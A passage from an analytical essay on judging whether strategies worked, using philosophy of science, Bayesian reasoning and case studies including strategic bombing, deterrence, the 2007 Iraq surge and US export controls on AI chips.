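American officials expected the aid to be enough. But to take part, European governments had to accept the revival of West Germany and put communists out of office, which raised tension with Moscow. After the Soviet-backed coup in Czechoslovakia and the blockade of Berlin in 1948, Europeans were too frightened for reforms to proceed. Officials concluded that recovery depended on security, so they added military aid and the NATO alliance, neither of which they had planned. In Asia, they wanted to revive Japan, which needed markets and raw materials in Southeast Asia. By the early 1950s, the United States was paying most of the cost of France's war in Indochina.

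Betts could cite nearly all of this as evidence for his critiques. Brands thinks the aim was sound but the methods needed adjusting, and he has a good case for Europe. The officials expected a specific result, saw that it didn't happen, identified the missing condition and supplied it, and Western Europe recovered. Indochina is harder to defend as adaptation, because the logic of their strategy led the officials into a commitment that later proved disastrous.

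The political scientists David Edelstein and Ronald Krebs attributed American policy to the country's great power and liberal political culture, and argued that strategy was an explanation added afterwards. Brands and Patrick Porter replied in *Why Grand Strategy Still Matters in a World of Chaos*, published in The National Interest, that America had both the power and the culture in 1919 and still withdrew from Europe, whereas after 1945 it stayed. Power and culture therefore cannot explain the difference on their own. The comparison does not show that strategy explains it either, because by 1945 the country had also lived through a second world war and faced a much stronger Soviet Union.

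### Whether doubt can justify restraint

Edelstein and Krebs advised Washington to stop making grand plans, deal with each case as it arises and avoid peripheral interventions. Brands and Porter reply that this advice is itself a grand strategy, because nobody can call an intervention peripheral without a view of what is central. They add that new weapons often take decades to build, so somebody has to guess now what the country will need them for.

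In his answer to the critique about randomness, Betts had argued more generally that anyone who rejects prediction altogether has no reason to choose one action over another. A complete sceptic cannot say that an invasion will probably fail, and cannot recommend staying at home either, because that advice depends on a prediction that staying at home will turn out better. Even the claim that doing nothing is cheaper is a forecast.

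This objection does not refute partial scepticism, which still gives an argument for restraint. In a war, soldiers die and the government spends money from the first link in the chain, but the political benefit comes only at the last. Someone who trusts short chains more than long ones can therefore be fairly sure of the deaths and spending while doubting the benefit. This fits Betts's advice to keep plans simple and to fight only when the expected gain is large.

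The argument is weaker when staying out of a war would also do harm quickly. If an invader is already at the border, refusing to fight may lead to defeat in a single step, while the path from fighting to victory has more steps. Churchill believed he was in that position in May 1940.

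## How strategic theories survive evidence against them

When a strategy fails, its supporters can usually blame something else, and sometimes they are right. But supporters of a bad strategy can do the same, so everyone else needs a way to judge whether the explanation is true.

### Which belief a failure counts against

The French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) noticed this problem in his own field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, he held that experiments do not straightforwardly refute hypotheses. A physicist can derive a prediction from a hypothesis only by adding assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings, so an experiment tests the hypothesis and those assumptions together. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all knowledge claims, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis. The Stanford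 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a failed prediction leaves open which belief to give up.

In strategic terms, let *H* be the causal claim, *A* its auxiliary assumptions and *O* the outcome:

if *H* and *A*, then *O*

not *O*

therefore not both *H* and *A*

In the sanctions example, *H* might be that sanctions will bring about a withdrawal by costing business owners money, and *A* might be that no neighbouring country will resell the banned goods. If the troops stay, at least one of these is false, but logic alone does not show which.

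Probability gives a better idea of how much to doubt each claim. Suppose an analyst gives *H* a probability of 0.6 and *A* a probability of 0.7, and treats them as independent. She thinks the troops are certain to withdraw if both claims are true and have a 0.2 chance of withdrawing otherwise. Both are true with probability 0.42, so the chance that the troops stay is 0.58 × 0.8 = 0.464. If the troops stay, *H* can be true only if *A* is false, and the probability of that combination is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.144. The probability of *H* therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.144 / 0.464, or about 0.31. The same steps lower the probability of *A* from 0.7 to 0.224 / 0.464, or about 0.48.

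Now suppose she had doubted from the start that the neighbour would cooperate, and had given *A* only 0.3.

| | Before | After the troops stay |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy *H*, with a fairly safe assumption | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| The safe assumption *A* | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Strategy *H*, with a doubtful assumption | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| The doubtful assumption *A* | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Most of the blame falls on the doubtful assumption, so the probability of *H* drops only slightly. Three failed campaigns like this, each with its own doubtful assumption, would lower it to 0.34, which is still higher than after a single failure with a fairly safe assumption. A doubtful assumption also makes success weaker evidence for the strategy. If the troops had left, the probability of *H* would have risen to 0.85 with the safe assumption but only to 0.77 with the doubtful one.

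The analyst can do much better by investigating *A* directly. If she finds that the neighbour resold nothing, the probability of *H* falls to zero, because she had been certain the troops would withdraw if both *A* and *H* were true. If she finds that the neighbour resold the goods, the probability returns to 0.6, because the troops then had an 80 per cent chance of staying whether or not *H* was true. Confirming the excuse therefore restores her earlier confidence in the strategy without increasing it.

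### Lakatos on good and bad excuses

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists were often right to blame a failed prediction on their auxiliary assumptions rather than on their basic ideas. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* describes his work as partly an attempt to combine Popper's ideas with Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific change. In his view, scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of basic ideas that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they revise when predictions fail.

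Lakatos judged a research programme by its revisions. In the extract *Science as Successful Prediction*, he accepts a new version of a theory only if it has "corroborated excess empirical content" over the old one, meaning that it leads to the discovery of new facts. A programme is progressive if its revisions keep producing new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if its revisions only explain failures after they happen.

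Astronomy has examples of both a good revision and a bad one. By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory but dropped the assumption that all the planets were known. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unknown planet, Vulcan, near the Sun. Nobody could confirm its existence, and Einstein eventually explained Mercury's orbit with a different theory of gravity.

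Le Verrier's reasoning was equally respectable for each planet he proposed, and only the search showed which one was real. When a supporter of sanctions blames a neighbouring country for their failure, that claim can be tested in a similar way. If it is right, customs records should show the neighbour importing far more machine parts after the sanctions began than before. If they don't, the supporter needs another excuse, and people should be harder to persuade the next time.

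Lakatos set no deadline for a degenerating research programme to recover. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that without a deadline, Lakatos's standard gives nobody a reason to abandon a programme. Lakatos accepted that scientists could persist with a failing programme if they admitted the risk. A physicist who does this mostly wastes her own time, but thousands of people can die when a government persists with a failing strategy.

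### How experts defend failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades asking experts to forecast political events. By 2003 he had collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He went back to some of them once the outcomes were known. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, he examined which defences the mistaken experts used and whether these helped them keep their beliefs.

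Tetlock identified seven. The examples in this table apply them to an expert who wrongly forecast that sanctions would end an occupation.

| Defence | What the expert might say | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | "They never imposed the sanctions I meant" | The original wording of the forecast |
| An outside shock | "The rise in oil prices rescued the ruler" | Whether the ruler's income really rose by enough to matter |
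| Nearly right | "He was about to withdraw when the generals stopped him" | Records of what the government discussed |
| Wrong timing | "He will leave, but later" | A new date |
| Politics is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast these things" | Whether the expert also says this after a success |
| The right mistake | "It was better to expect too much of sanctions than to go to war" | Whether the expert compared the two errors beforehand |
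| Unlikely things happen | "I said 80 per cent, not 100" | How often the expert's other 80 per cent forecasts come true |

Each of these defences may be correct. Some experts who had expected communist rule in the Soviet Union to last argued that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 came close to succeeding, and they may be right. The problem is that experts used the defences unevenly, a pattern Tetlock captured in the subtitle of one of his articles, "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". Experts whose forecasts had failed found the defences much more persuasive than those whose forecasts had come true.

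In some exercises he also asked experts beforehand how likely an event was if their own view was correct and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. Bayes' rule then gives how much they should change their minds. For example, an expert might be 80 per cent sure of her view and think the event has a 90 per cent chance if she is right and a 30 per cent chance if she is wrong. If the event does not happen, her odds of 4 to 1 should be multiplied by 0.1/0.7, which lowers her confidence to about 36 per cent. Experts whose predictions failed generally lowered their confidence much less than their own estimates implied, while those who had been right were readier to raise theirs.

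Tetlock also gave experts on the Soviet Union imaginary discoveries from the Kremlin's archives, which supported their views in some versions and contradicted them in others. The experts judged the research methods more harshly when they disliked the result. Historians hope that records of what Soviet leaders believed will settle debates about theories such as containment, but experts can reject those records too.

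### Coercive bombing

Air forces have tried for about a century to make governments give in by bombing them, so there are many cases to compare. Between the world wars, instructors at the US Air Corps Tactical School, which trained American air officers, taught a theory of how this would work:

bombers reach their targets → the economy breaks down → civilians lose the will to fight → the government gives in

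They also assumed that bombers flying in formation by day could defend themselves without fighter escorts. On 14 October 1943, 291 American bombers set out for the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt and 60 did not return. The commanders kept the theory but changed the assumption, arguing that bombers would get through if fighters escorted them all the way. When enough long-range fighters arrived early in 1944, bomber losses became bearable and the German fighter force lost control of the air. By Lakatos's standard this was a good revision. But it supported only the first link in the theory, that bombers could get through, and gave no evidence that bombing would make civilians stop fighting.

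The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which President Roosevelt ordered near the end of the war, examined the later links. Its Morale Division interviewed 3,711 German civilians about how bombing had affected their willingness to support the war. It found that morale fell, but was not much lower in the most heavily bombed towns than in moderately bombed ones. The Survey's *Summary Report* (1945) concluded that Germans had lost faith in victory and in their leaders but had kept working efficiently as long as they had the means. It attributed much of this continued work to the power of a police state. Germans questioned by an occupying army had reasons to shade their answers, but German arms production also supports the finding, since it kept rising until the summer of 1944.

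Airmen could still find support for their views in the report, which also called Allied airpower decisive in the war in Western Europe. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Was Decisive* (2009) took its headline from that judgment. According to the magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (2008), General Carl Spaatz, who had commanded the American strategic bombers, supposedly refused to read the report.

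### Rolling Thunder and the gradualism defence

From 1965 to 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder, hoping to make the North end the insurgency in the South. President Johnson feared bringing China into the war, so he increased the bombing slowly, paused it several times and restricted attacks near the main cities. North Vietnam kept fighting.

Many airmen blamed this gradualism. They thought Johnson had given the enemy time to adapt, and that a sudden, heavy campaign would have worked. Their argument is about an auxiliary assumption, and it is testable because it predicts that bombing without such limits will succeed. Events in 1972 seemed to confirm it. In Operations Linebacker I and II, President Nixon allowed much heavier attacks, including eleven days of bombing around Hanoi and Haiphong in December. North Vietnam signed a peace agreement the next month.

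Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has another explanation for why bombing North Vietnam achieved more in 1972 than between 1965 and 1968. He points out in *Hammer and Anvil* that the 1972 bombing killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage, so greater suffering cannot explain the better result. The North had changed how it fought. In the 1960s it relied on guerrillas, who needed few supplies that bombers could destroy. In 1972 it invaded the South with a conventional army, and American aircraft helped South Vietnamese troops stop it.

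A defender of the gradualism argument can reply that the speed of the bombing mattered more than the total damage. The comparison can't show whether this is true, because several things changed at once. In *The Limits of Air Power*, the historian Mark Clodfelter attributes the better result in 1972 to narrower American aims, looser restrictions on bombing, and the North's conventional campaign. By then Nixon no longer insisted that northern troops leave the South, so he was asking for much less than Johnson had.

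Evidence from other wars is harder for the airmen to explain. The Allies bombed Germany without pauses or protected cities, and Germany fought until the Red Army reached Berlin. In 2003 the United States opened its invasion of Iraq with three days of "shock and awe" meant to make the leadership surrender, which according to Pape promptly failed. The Iraqi case tests a different mechanism, since the planners aimed at leaders instead of civilian morale. But if gradualism caused the failure in Vietnam, campaigns without it should have done noticeably better.

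### Pape's test and the airmen's reply

Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, set out to compare the mechanisms across every strategic air campaign from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991, 40 cases by his own later count. He distinguished four strategies. Punishment hurts civilians so that they or their government will want to stop fighting, and risk does the same in gradually increasing steps. Decapitation attacks leaders and their communications. Denial attacks the enemy's ability to win the war militarily.

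If punishment works, governments should give in when their people suffer most, whereas if denial works, they should give in when their military plan is failing, regardless of how much civilians have suffered. Pape found that coercion most often succeeded through denial and that punishment rarely, if ever, worked. In *Bombing to Win*, an article named after Pape's book, Mace quotes Pape's conclusion that "no strategic bombing campaign has ever yielded decisive results."

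The apparent contradiction comes from two different uses of "decisive". In the Survey, it meant that airpower had contributed greatly to an Allied victory, while Pape asked whether bombing made a government concede before its enemies had beaten it.

The best reply on behalf of airpower disputes how Pape defined success. Venable and Lukasik (2021), in *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25*, note that he counted a campaign as successful only if the enemy gave in "long before complete military defeat." The bombing of Germany therefore counts as a failure, even if it made the advance to Berlin much easier. They cite the historian Adam Tooze, who found that attacks on the German economy and transport after September 1944 had immediate and devastating effects. They also argue that Pape's categories overlap. Bombing a power station can shut down air defences (denial), isolate commanders (decapitation) and darken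 homes (punishment), so which mechanism is credited depends partly on how the analyst labels the attack.

Pape has a good answer on Germany, because he set out to explain coercion, and a government that fights until its capital falls has not been coerced. The overlap is a bigger problem for him. A fair test would require the labelling to be done by someone who does not know how each campaign ended.

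Venable and Lukasik also concede a lot, accepting that punishment probably does not work and that airpower does not win wars alone. They abandon the interwar theory's hard core and claim only that strategic bombing can help other forces win. This claim is still testable, since it predicts that soldiers at the front will run short of fuel or transport soon after the bombing, as Tooze's evidence suggests the Germans did.

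Pape has also had to explain evidence against his theory. In 1999, three years after his book appeared, NATO bombed Serbia to stop its persecution of Albanians in Kosovo. Attacks on Serbian forces there achieved little, and the expulsions of Albanians accelerated. NATO turned to targets deep inside Serbia, and President Slobodan Milosevic eventually gave up the province. Venable and Lukasik credit the strategic bombing, along with diplomatic and economic pressure. Pape admits that this is the one case in a century where punishing civilians may have worked, but thinks Milosevic more probably gave in because he feared a ground invasion. He points to over 35,000 NATO combat troops on Kosovo's borders, and to a Russian envoy's statement on 8 June that NATO had a plan for a ground operation. The troops are reasonable evidence, but the statement is weaker because Milosevic had already accepted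 the peace terms on 3 June.

Pape's record on later wars is also mixed. In January 2015 he and two colleagues recommended defeating the Islamic State with air strikes in support of local ground forces. The United States and its partners did roughly this, and by early 2018 the group had lost its territory. Pape made the recommendation before the result was known, so this counts in his favour. When the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021 despite years of American air support, he said that air strikes cannot work unless local troops are willing to fight. The Afghan army did desert in large numbers, but its desertion was also how the strategy failed, so to use willingness to fight as a condition he would need a way to measure it before the battle.

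### Deterrence and events that do not happen

Deterrence is harder to test than coercive bombing, where an observer can at least see whether the enemy changes course. The encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory* calls general deterrence successful when somebody who would otherwise have acted refrains for fear of the consequences. An observer can see that nobody attacked, but not whether anybody would have attacked without the threat.

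Years of peace are weak evidence that a threat is deterring a rival. Suppose the chance of a year without an attack is 99 per cent if the threat works and 97 per cent if it makes no difference. Each peaceful year multiplies the odds that the threat works by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. Forty such years would multiply the odds by only about 2.3, and a single attack would divide them by three.

Even an attack need not count against the general theory. In its usual form, a rational attacker refrains if

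*qC* > *pB*

where *q* is the chance that the defender carries out its threat, *C* the cost to the attacker if it does, *p* the chance that the attack succeeds and *B* the benefit of success. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 although Israel was militarily stronger. A defender of the theory can say that President Sadat wanted the Sinai peninsula back so badly that *B* was enormous, or that he expected the superpowers to stop the war early, which made *C* small. Both may be true. But if the only evidence for the values is the attack itself, any decision at all fits the inequality.

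Stronger versions of deterrence theory add assumptions about leaders. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, in *Rational Deterrence Theory* (1989), listed several, including that would-be attackers are risk-prone, try to maximise their gains and face no domestic constraints. They argued that studies of actual leaders contradict these assumptions, since such attackers are fairly uncommon and leaders sometimes calculate as the theory expects but then act differently. They were responding to Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, who had objected in the same journal issue that studies of crises are a biased sample, because a crisis begins only after deterrence has already partly failed. That bias is a serious problem for using such cases to estimate how often deterrence works, but evidence from a crisis can still contradict an assumption about how leaders think.

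A theorist can escape Lebow and Stein's evidence by dropping the added assumptions and keeping the inequality, but the theory then predicts very little. Downs (1989), in *The Rational Deterrence Debate*, wanted the two sides to combine their work. He thought the rational theory would not describe the world until theorists had removed or built in the biases that case studies reveal. Building them in helps only if the theorist does so before looking at the next case. The claim that leaders underestimate threats from distant defenders explains only one attack if a theorist makes it afterward. A theorist who makes it beforehand has to expect more attacks on distant allies than on near ones, other things being equal, and other people can check this by counting attacks.

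## Judging whether a strategy worked when it happened only once

Counting attacks works when there are many cases, but a government's biggest strategic choices usually happen once, and several possible causes change at the same time. When violence in Iraq fell sharply in 2007, the United States had just sent more troops, changed how they fought and begun paying former insurgents. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the extra troops, so it is hard to tell whether they made the difference.

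Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, explains the problem using degrees of freedom, which are the number of cases, minus the number of possible causes, minus one. One case and one cause give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and each further cause lowers the number by one. When the number is negative, the data cannot support any causal claim, so the analyst has to add cases, either real or imagined. In everyday judgement, people tend to skip this step and judge the strategy by its result.

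### Judging a decision by its result

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on the habit of judging a decision by its outcome. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read about 15 medical decisions and rated the thinking behind each from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The average rating was 0.85 when the students read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

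Over seven such pairs, students rated decisions that turned out well 0.70 higher on average. Every student saw both versions, spaced apart, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably understated the effect. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should matter. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

In another experiment, 40 students rated the choice of a man who could take $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave the gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They gave the safe choice 9.3 if they learned that the gamble would have won, and 15.1 if it would have lost. The original samples were small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case, and found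 a bias in the same direction.

Outcomes are sometimes relevant, though. If nobody knows what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is some reason to suspect carelessness. Outcomes can also teach people about the odds. Suppose you don't know the mix of colours in a deck and think every mix is equally likely. If you draw a red card, put it back and reshuffle, the chance that the next card will be red rises from a half to about two thirds. With an ordinary deck it would stay at a half, because you already know the mix.

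Strategies are more like the unknown deck, so a single success or failure is some evidence about the strategist's causal claim, but it cannot show whether she reasoned well from what she knew beforehand.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In the fifth experiment, 111 students imagined that somebody else was drawing cards on behalf of them both. In one condition, this person drew first from a deck of unknown mix and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching made sense if the first card was black, which lost, but much less sense if it was red, which won. Among students who saw two wins, 13 became more willing to let this person choose for them again and one became less willing. Among those who saw two losses, three became more willing and 12 less, although switching was the better decision in their case.

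### Imagined cases and real ones

In Fearon's account, an analyst who thinks *C* caused *E* can imagine that *C* had been absent and ask whether *E* would still have happened, or she can look for real cases without *C* and see how often *E* happened there.

Real cases may differ in some other way that also affects *E*. In an imagined case, the analyst can hold everything else fixed, but she may invent the answer. Fearon says an imagined case becomes credible when the analyst supports it with facts about the situation and with general principles that are independent of the claim she is testing. "If I had struck that match, it would have lit" is believable because of the chemistry of matches and the fact that this one was dry.

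Stephen Van Evera used this method on the First World War. He argued that Europe's leaders went to war partly because they wrongly believed that whoever attacked first would have a great advantage. To support this, he imagined the July 1914 crisis with leaders who understood how strong defenders were. They would have had less reason to rush their armies into position, so mistakes would have been easier to reverse, and the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed small. His general principle was that leaders act rationally on their beliefs. Scott Sagan accepted the method but disputed the scenario, arguing that purely defensive armies could not have protected distant allies, which might have encouraged other wars.

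Anyone arguing about which of two causes mattered more has to imagine at least two cases, one with only the first cause and one with only the second. Statistical analysis also relies on imagined cases. Someone who estimates a policy's effect by comparing many countries has to assume that the countries' other characteristics would not have differed systematically if they had received different policies. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) concludes that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, because both depend on their assumptions, logic and fit with the evidence.

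The method is easy to abuse. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that leaders defend their policies by stressing that the alternatives would have brought disaster. By Fearon's standard, such a leader must explain why the disaster would have followed, on grounds other than confidence in the policy.

### Tests inside a single case

Political scientists also look for evidence of the steps between a suspected cause and the outcome, a method called process tracing. They work out what each explanation implies about who knew what and in what order things happened, then check the record. Such evidence could show whether containment influenced Soviet leaders.

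An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing is only weak evidence for it. Passing a smoking-gun test is strong evidence for an explanation, while failing weakens it only slightly. To see the difference in the sanctions example, suppose the occupying army has left and an analyst thinks the ruler gave in to business owners.

| Test | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio if found | Likelihood ratio if not found |
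|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: the ruler knew that the owners were losing money | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6 | 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125 |
| Smoking gun: minutes record him telling his generals that the owners had forced his hand | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 / 0.02 = 10 | 0.80 / 0.98 ≈ 0.8 |

If we start from even odds each time, Bayes' rule turns these ratios into probabilities. If the ruler knew about the losses, the probability of the claim rises only to 61 per cent, because he would probably have known even if the claim were false. If he did not know, it falls to 11 per cent. Finding the minutes raises it to 91 per cent, while failing to find them lowers it only to 45 per cent, since rulers seldom say such things in front of a secretary.

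These numbers assume that the analyst searched carefully for the minutes. If the government burned its records, the missing minutes aren't evidence either way. As with the silent business owners, the analyst should also set the probabilities before searching.

### The 2007 surge in Iraq

Rumelt credited Iraq's improvement mainly to General Petraeus's policy of protecting civilians, but extra troops arrived at the same time. In January 2007 President George W. Bush announced a reinforcement of about 30,000 soldiers, known as the surge. Petraeus moved troops from large fortified bases to small ones and sent them on foot patrols. Monthly American military deaths fell from 126 in May to 23 in December, and monthly civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 to around 500.

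Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro (2012), in *Testing the Surge*, compared four explanations. (Stephen Biddle is a political scientist, not to be confused with the historian Tami Davis Biddle.)

| Explanation | Why violence fell | What the evidence should then show |
|---|---|---|
| The surge | More troops with better methods overwhelmed the insurgents | Violence drops steeply even before local insurgents change sides |
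| The Sunni Awakening | Sunni insurgents broke with al-Qaida in Iraq in return for American pay and a truce | The same bargain works without the surge |
| Sectarian cleansing | Sunnis and Shia had separated, so little was left to fight over | Violence is concentrated in mixed areas and stops once they separate |
| Surge and Awakening together | Troops protected the defectors, who told them where the remaining insurgents were | Violence drops faster once the defectors have organised |

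They used 193,264 military reports of violent incidents from 2004 to 2008, together with interviews with seventy coalition officers. The interviews covered 22 of the 25 districts where 90 per cent of the recorded violence in 2006 occurred. Earlier writers had complained that Iraq was a single observation. By comparing places and months within the country, the three researchers could apply Fearon's second method, which uses real cases, to an event that happened only once.

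The cleansing explanation fails something close to a hoop test. Much of the violence in 2005 and 2006 took place in Anbar, an almost entirely Sunni province with almost no Shia to separate from Sunnis. Violence also began to fall in Sunni areas eight months before it fell in mixed ones. In Baghdad, fighting continued after neighbourhoods became uniformly Shia because the Mahdi Army, a Shia militia led by Muqtada al-Sadr, used each captured neighbourhood as a base for attacking the next. Plenty of Sunni territory remained when the violence fell.

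Biddle and colleagues judged whether the Awakening could have succeeded alone by looking at four earlier attempts by Sunni groups to change sides, all of which collapsed. In 2004 the Albu Nimr tribe offered to fight al-Qaida, and the Americans assigned a dozen Special Forces soldiers to help protect it. Al-Qaida killed many of the tribesmen, and the alliance broke up. Seventeen tribal elders formed the Anbar People's Council in late 2005, and almost half of them had been assassinated by the end of January 2006. The Sons of Iraq, the groups that formed in 2006 and 2007, faced similar attacks but had American troops close by.

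These comparisons are better evidence for the methods than for the extra 30,000 troops. The United States already had 150,000 to 155,000 troops in Iraq, well above the usual number, during two of the failed attempts. The successful Awakening began in Ramadi in autumn 2006, before the reinforcements arrived, under a colonel who was already using methods like Petraeus's. Biddle and colleagues accept that the reinforcements, the methods or both may have been necessary. One of the four attempts also broke down largely because the Americans wanted the recruits to serve away from home, which had little to do with protection.

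The hardest comparison is between the surge alone and the surge with the Awakening. Biddle and colleagues identified when the Sons of Iraq formed in each of 38 local areas, then measured how fast violence was changing in the three months before and after. To compare violent areas with quiet ones, they expressed violence as a percentage of each area's worst month. On average, it was falling by 2.5 percentage points a month before the Sons of Iraq formed and by 5.8 afterwards. It fell faster afterwards in 24 of the 38 areas. In all 19 areas where violence was still rising when the group formed, the trend then reversed.

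From this they estimated what would have happened without the Awakening. If violence had kept falling at the earlier, slower rate, then by July 2008, when the last surge brigade left, it would have been no lower than in mid-2006. The estimate relies on an observed trend and assumes that the slow rate would have continued.

A supporter of the surge could still argue that the insurgents changed sides because the surge was beating them. Biddle and colleagues answer that when the Sons of Iraq formed in these areas, violence there still averaged 97 per cent of its pre-surge level, so the insurgents had little reason to think they were losing to the Americans. They were more afraid of the Shia militias. But Biddle and colleagues admit that nobody has systematic evidence of what Sunni leaders were thinking, and a smoking gun would have to come from such evidence.

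They concluded that the surge and the Awakening were both necessary and neither was sufficient. According to the Belfer Center's policy brief on the study, violence would probably have stayed high without the surge.

### What the critics disputed

Fourteen of the 38 areas did not fit the combined explanation. Biddle and colleagues argued that only three of them clearly supported the surge alone, and they explained the other eleven by special circumstances. For example, violence fell early in parts of Diyala province because some 25,000 American soldiers had concentrated there, which commanders could not have repeated across the country. That is a good reason to set those areas aside. But Biddle and colleagues did not examine the 24 favourable areas individually in the same way, and an explanation will usually look better if only the cases against it are examined like this.

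In *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq*, Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues checked the month-by-month graphs for the areas counted as supporting the thesis. In eight of them, violence was already falling before the Sons of Iraq formed and did not fall sharply soon afterwards. In Mansour, a Baghdad neighbourhood, it was higher afterwards and dropped only months later. Without those eight, 16 of 38 areas fit the thesis, or 42 per cent. They also objected that the sample left out places where no Sons of Iraq ever formed, such as Sadr City, al-Sadr's stronghold in Baghdad, which could have shown how violence changed without them.

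They gave much of the credit to a cease-fire the Americans had not planned. Al-Sadr told his militia to stop fighting at the end of August 2007. Civilian deaths counted by the independent project Iraq Body Count fell from 2,390 in August to 1,287 in September. In a survey taken the week before the cease-fire, 24 per cent of Iraqis said security in their own neighbourhood had improved over the past six months and 31 per cent said it had got worse. By March 2008, the figures were 46 and 17 per cent.

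Biddle and colleagues had already given part of an answer in the original article, which treats the cease-fire as a result of the surge and the Awakening. In their account, once Sunni insurgents stopped attacking, Shia civilians had less need of a militia that was also robbing them, and American brigades were free to fight it. They also compared violence before and after the Sons of Iraq formed, over every period from one to twelve months, and it always fell at least 1.9 times as fast afterward.

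The dates in their data help to judge both sides. In eight areas the Sons of Iraq formed in May 2007, so the three-month comparison was over by the time of al-Sadr's cease-fire. The cease-fire therefore cannot explain why all eight count as favourable, although the critics dispute several of them. But 14 of the 18 areas where groups formed before August fit the explanation, compared with only 10 of the 20 where they formed later. A nationwide change in mid-2007 may have helped the earlier groups look effective, or the later areas may already have been calmer, so violence could not fall as far. Comparing each area with similar ones that had no Sons of Iraq in the same month would help to separate these two possibilities.

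Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, reexamined the military's incident data and found that violence had generally peaked before the surge. If they are right, Iraq might have become calmer without the surge, though more slowly, and calling the extra troops "necessary" is too strong.

The evidence against cleansing as the main cause is strong, and the failed alliances are good evidence that defectors needed protection. It is much less certain how much each remaining cause contributed. Even Hagan and colleagues think the surge helped, by giving al-Sadr an occasion to rein in his militia, so the dispute is mostly about which other causes it combined with.

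Biddle and colleagues also applied the combined explanation to Afghanistan. They warned in 2012 that reinforcements there should not produce results like those in Iraq in 2007, because no large part of the Taliban had changed sides, and the reinforcements did not. This supports the explanation only modestly, because people who thought the surge had done nothing in Iraq expected the same outcome.

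### American export controls on AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips for AI, and of the equipment for making them. The government's stated concern was military. A few weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. The strategy makes a chain:

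export controls → fewer advanced chips in China → less computing power for Chinese developers → later or weaker Chinese models → a lasting American advantage

Four years later, people usually judge it by how far Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from about four to fourteen months. In autumn 2026 the strongest general-purpose models still came from American companies.

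People often confuse this figure with the lag of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Only the Chinese lag helps show whether the controls worked. In late 2025 Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at about three months on average. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Meta and OpenAI have published some too, and some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed. The open-weight lag therefore depends on what companies choose to publish. It could shrink without any change in China if Meta released a better open model, and it could grow while Chinese developers were catching up if they stopped publishing their models.

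Even that lag does not measure what the controls did. Their effect is

effect = lag with the controls − lag without them

and only the first term is observable. If Chinese models would have been three months behind without the controls, the controls added four months. If they would have been seven months behind anyway, the controls added nothing. If Chinese companies would have been ten months behind because they would have had less reason to use chips efficiently, the controls shortened the lag by three months. A seven-month gap fits all three.

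Comparing the years before and after October 2022 helps very little. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and companies in both countries began spending far more on language models, so the controls and the boom started almost together. The controls also kept changing. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold China versions that stayed just within the first limits, until the US government tightened the rules a year later. In 2025 the government restricted and then allowed sales of another less powerful chip, and in December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Chinese buyers also stockpiled chips, smuggled them and rented computing power abroad. Any estimate of the controls' effect therefore combines the effects of all these rule changes and the buyers' responses.

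Other countries can serve as real comparisons for judging the export controls on China. French developers can buy Nvidia's best chips and still trail the leading American companies, so developers can trail without export controls. But France has far fewer AI engineers than China and a smaller home market, so it is a poor guide to how China would do without the controls.

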